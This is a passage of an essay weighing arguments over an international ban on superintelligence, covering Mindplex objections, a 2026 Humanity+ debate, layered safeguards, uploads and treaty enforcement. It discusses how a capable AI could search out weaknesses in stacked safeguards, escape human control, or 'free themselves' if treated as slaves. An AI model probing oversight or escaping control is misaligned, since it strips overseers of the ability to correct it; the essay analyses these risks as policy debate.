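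Mindplex also warned that research would move to China, rogue states and criminals, so that "if ASI [artificial superintelligence] is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". Scher and colleagues agree that a national ban would fail. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might gain a couple of years. Their agreement therefore includes China from the start and covers every country. Gangs and terrorists are a lesser worry as long as training takes thousands of specialised chips that come from three factories.

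The objection is much more damaging to the Sanders and Casar bill, which would stop American companies while diplomats were still seeking an agreement. Casar acknowledged to reporters that some people opposed a compulsory pause at home without a deal abroad. Roll Call reported that he also said no other industry is allowed to set its own level of risk. That is a good argument for compulsion, but it doesn't explain why America should go first.

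The writer's third point was that only a good superintelligence can protect people from a bad one, as antivirus software protects computers. Suppose five groups each try to build a good one, and each has an independent 80% chance of succeeding. If the first to finish can restrain the others, the chance of a good outcome is 80%. But if a single bad superintelligence can cause a catastrophe, all five groups have to succeed, and the chance falls to about 33%. MIRI's researchers think nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, so they would put each group's chance far below 80%.

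The statement would also allow a protector to be built. The prohibition could end if scientists broadly agreed that somebody could build a controllable superintelligence and the public approved. Anyone who wants to rely on a good superintelligence needs to know beforehand that it will be good, which is much the same as the first condition.

The Mindplex writer belongs to a small group who believe that creating "our superintelligent mind children" is humanity's cosmic duty. He hopes that ordinary humans will remain relevant, but would oppose any ban whatever happened to them, and concludes "full speed ahead, and the universe will provide". Max More had warned extropians against this kind of faith in the 1990s.

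A duty to have successors doesn't settle when to have them. The draft treaty might last decades, but that delay is negligible on a cosmic scale. Somebody with this duty also has a reason to wait until people can choose the machine's goals, because a machine with a worthless goal, such as filling the galaxy with park benches, would be a poor successor. Only the American bill conflicts with the duty directly, because it would make the ban permanent. The writer asked for his group's voice to be counted, and it would be under the statement, which requires public support, but as one view among many and without a veto.

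### Black boxes and new mathematics

More, Sandberg, Vita-More and Yudkowsky met on 9 January 2026 at an online event held by Humanity+, the former World Transhumanist Association. A Mindplex writer reviewed the recording from the viewpoint of what the writer called the "hardline pro-AI camp". Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an unsigned summary, gives more of the individual arguments.

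Yudkowsky said that any superintelligence built by opaque methods would end in disaster, whether or not it was a language model. More asked why many AIs, trained differently and under different pressures, should all turn against people, and why they wouldn't compromise. Yudkowsky answered that a machine with a thousand goals, none of them friendly, is no safer than a machine with one unfriendly goal. This is true of a single machine, but it doesn't quite answer More's question of why so many separate machines should all lack friendly goals. Yudkowsky's reason is that they would all share the same fault, since their makers can't see or choose the goals of any of them.

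The Mindplex writer objected that people are black boxes to each other too, and sometimes surprise us horribly. But people can live with unpredictable neighbours because no neighbour can overpower everyone else. A mind we can't understand threatens humanity only if it has that kind of power, which Yudkowsky imagines a superintelligence would have.

According to Stellar Moments, More also doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence. He thought they were reaching the limits of growth and running short of good training data, and that they hadn't done anything truly novel.

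The last of these doubts is now out of date. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the size of the problem. In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this assumption, known as the Exponential Time Hypothesis. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the central algorithm with no human input. The month before, OpenAI's agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. That solution is less clearly novel, because a mathematician says OpenAI used his unpublished method, while OpenAI denies having seen his work (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026).

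These proofs remove one of More's reasons for expecting plenty of time. They don't show that such systems can run a company or plan a war, because a computer can check a proof and few other kinds of work have such a clear test of success. The proofs also make his main argument for AGI more plausible. He told the others that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that AGI might prevent it. A machine that finds algorithms nobody expected seems more likely to help with that than one that only repeats what it has read.

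### Layers with holes in them

Sandberg thought that nobody could prove a complex system perfectly safe, but that several imperfect safeguards might be enough. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because each safeguard has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

If four independent safeguards each miss one dangerous action in ten, only one in 10,000 gets past all four. A machine that makes a million attempts will still succeed about a hundred times, and an intelligent one will look for weaknesses instead of trying at random. Layered safeguards therefore work well against accidents and clumsy criminals, but much less well against a patient opponent cleverer than the people who built them. Sandberg conceded that the layers would eventually fail, and said the practical question was whether people could build enough of them.

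He also compared AI with nuclear weapons, which need control from above because market solutions don't work for them, and with computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep more or less in check. He placed AI somewhere between the two. This is sensible as a description of AI in general, but a single answer may not suit every kind of AI. Software that writes scam e-mails is like a virus, while a superintelligence that could defeat every government would be far worse than a nuclear bomb.

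Sandberg was also more hopeful than Yudkowsky about losing control of AI. He said natural selection had "totally lost control" of humans and had produced creatures much richer than anything it was selecting for, so AI might turn out the same way. Yudkowsky uses the same history as a warning. People are pleased with how it turned out because they were the ones who escaped control. With AI they would be in the position of natural selection, and what they wanted would no longer decide the outcome.

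### Meeting the machines halfway

According to Stellar Moments, Vita-More proposed at the meeting that alignment should be a two-way relationship. She argued that AI systems express preferences and that people should give these some weight, whether or not the systems are conscious. She said that all relationships need some slack, because people stop trading with anyone who takes every last coin. Mindplex reports the related argument that AIs treated as slaves will find ways to free themselves.

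This is reasonable advice for dealing with machines that are roughly as capable as people, and people would lose little by trying it. It is less likely to work with a machine far more powerful than everyone else, which could take what it wanted without trading. Treating such a machine fairly would help only if it cared about fairness, so people would first have to give it some of the right values.

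Vita-More told the other three that they were all good people who had known each other for decades but were "not aligned." The Mindplex writer took this as evidence that some misalignment is healthy. That is true among those four, because none of them could force the others to give way.

Yudkowsky was more open to uploading, which Sandberg has long favoured. He said that a hundred "extremely paranoid" uploads might improve one of themselves, watch what changed, and work carefully towards superintelligence from there. He argued that many people start out friendly, and that others can tell whether they are still friendly after being made cleverer. He had dismissed a similar plan from den Otter in 2000, but by 2026 he no longer had his own plan for building a friendly machine, so he had less to lose by accepting one.

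The draft treaty could hinder this. A hundred simulated brains might need far more computing power than anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, and the coalition could extend its research limits to other methods that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Governments would have to decide whether an improved upload was a person or a banned machine.

### Inspectors and air strikes

Max More thought that only a worldwide authoritarian regime could prevent people from developing AI, and that such a regime would itself be an existential threat. Scher and colleagues grant that their proposed agreement carries some of this risk, but think the present course carries more, because AI can also give a government the means of total surveillance.

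The longer a ban lasted, the more control it would need. Sandberg pointed out that AI keeps becoming smaller and more efficient, whereas enriching uranium still takes a huge plant. If the hardware needed for a dangerous system halved in cost every year, a threshold of $500,000 would have to fall to about $8,000 after six years, the price of a good workstation. A short pause needs inspectors in data centres, but a ban lasting decades might need them in people's homes. The limits on research are meant to prevent this by keeping training methods from improving. Without them, a treaty would become steadily more oppressive, but enforcing them means policing scientists from the beginning.

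Yudkowsky accepts a good deal of coercion. He spoke, half-jokingly, of "Moore's Law of Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If it took an IQ of 160 today, about 250,000 people could do it. In 22 and a half years the threshold would fall to 145, and about eleven million people could. His opponents answered with a "technological immune system" of vaccines and other defences, much as Moravec had answered Bill Joy in 2000.

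Vita-More asked him what he would do about a country that built AI despite a treaty. He described a scenario in which the United States and China agreed to a ban, North Korea broke it, and the two powers bombed its data centres with conventional weapons because they feared AI more than nuclear war. According to Mindplex, he would call that a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. Scher's talk also listed sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure as possible penalties. Sandberg thought a treaty was less far-fetched than it sounds, because dull bureaucratic agreements shape what governments do more than most people realise.

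Whether a strike on a data centre is justified depends almost entirely on what is inside. Suppose an attack on a nuclear-armed country carries a 5% chance of a war that kills ten million people, which is 500,000 deaths on average. If the data centre has a 10% chance of producing a machine that kills everyone, leaving it alone causes 800 million deaths on average, and the strike is easily justified. If the chance is one in 100,000, leaving it alone causes 80,000 deaths on average, and the strike does more harm than good. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that didn't exist, and the contents of a data centre would be harder to judge from outside than a stock of chemical shells.
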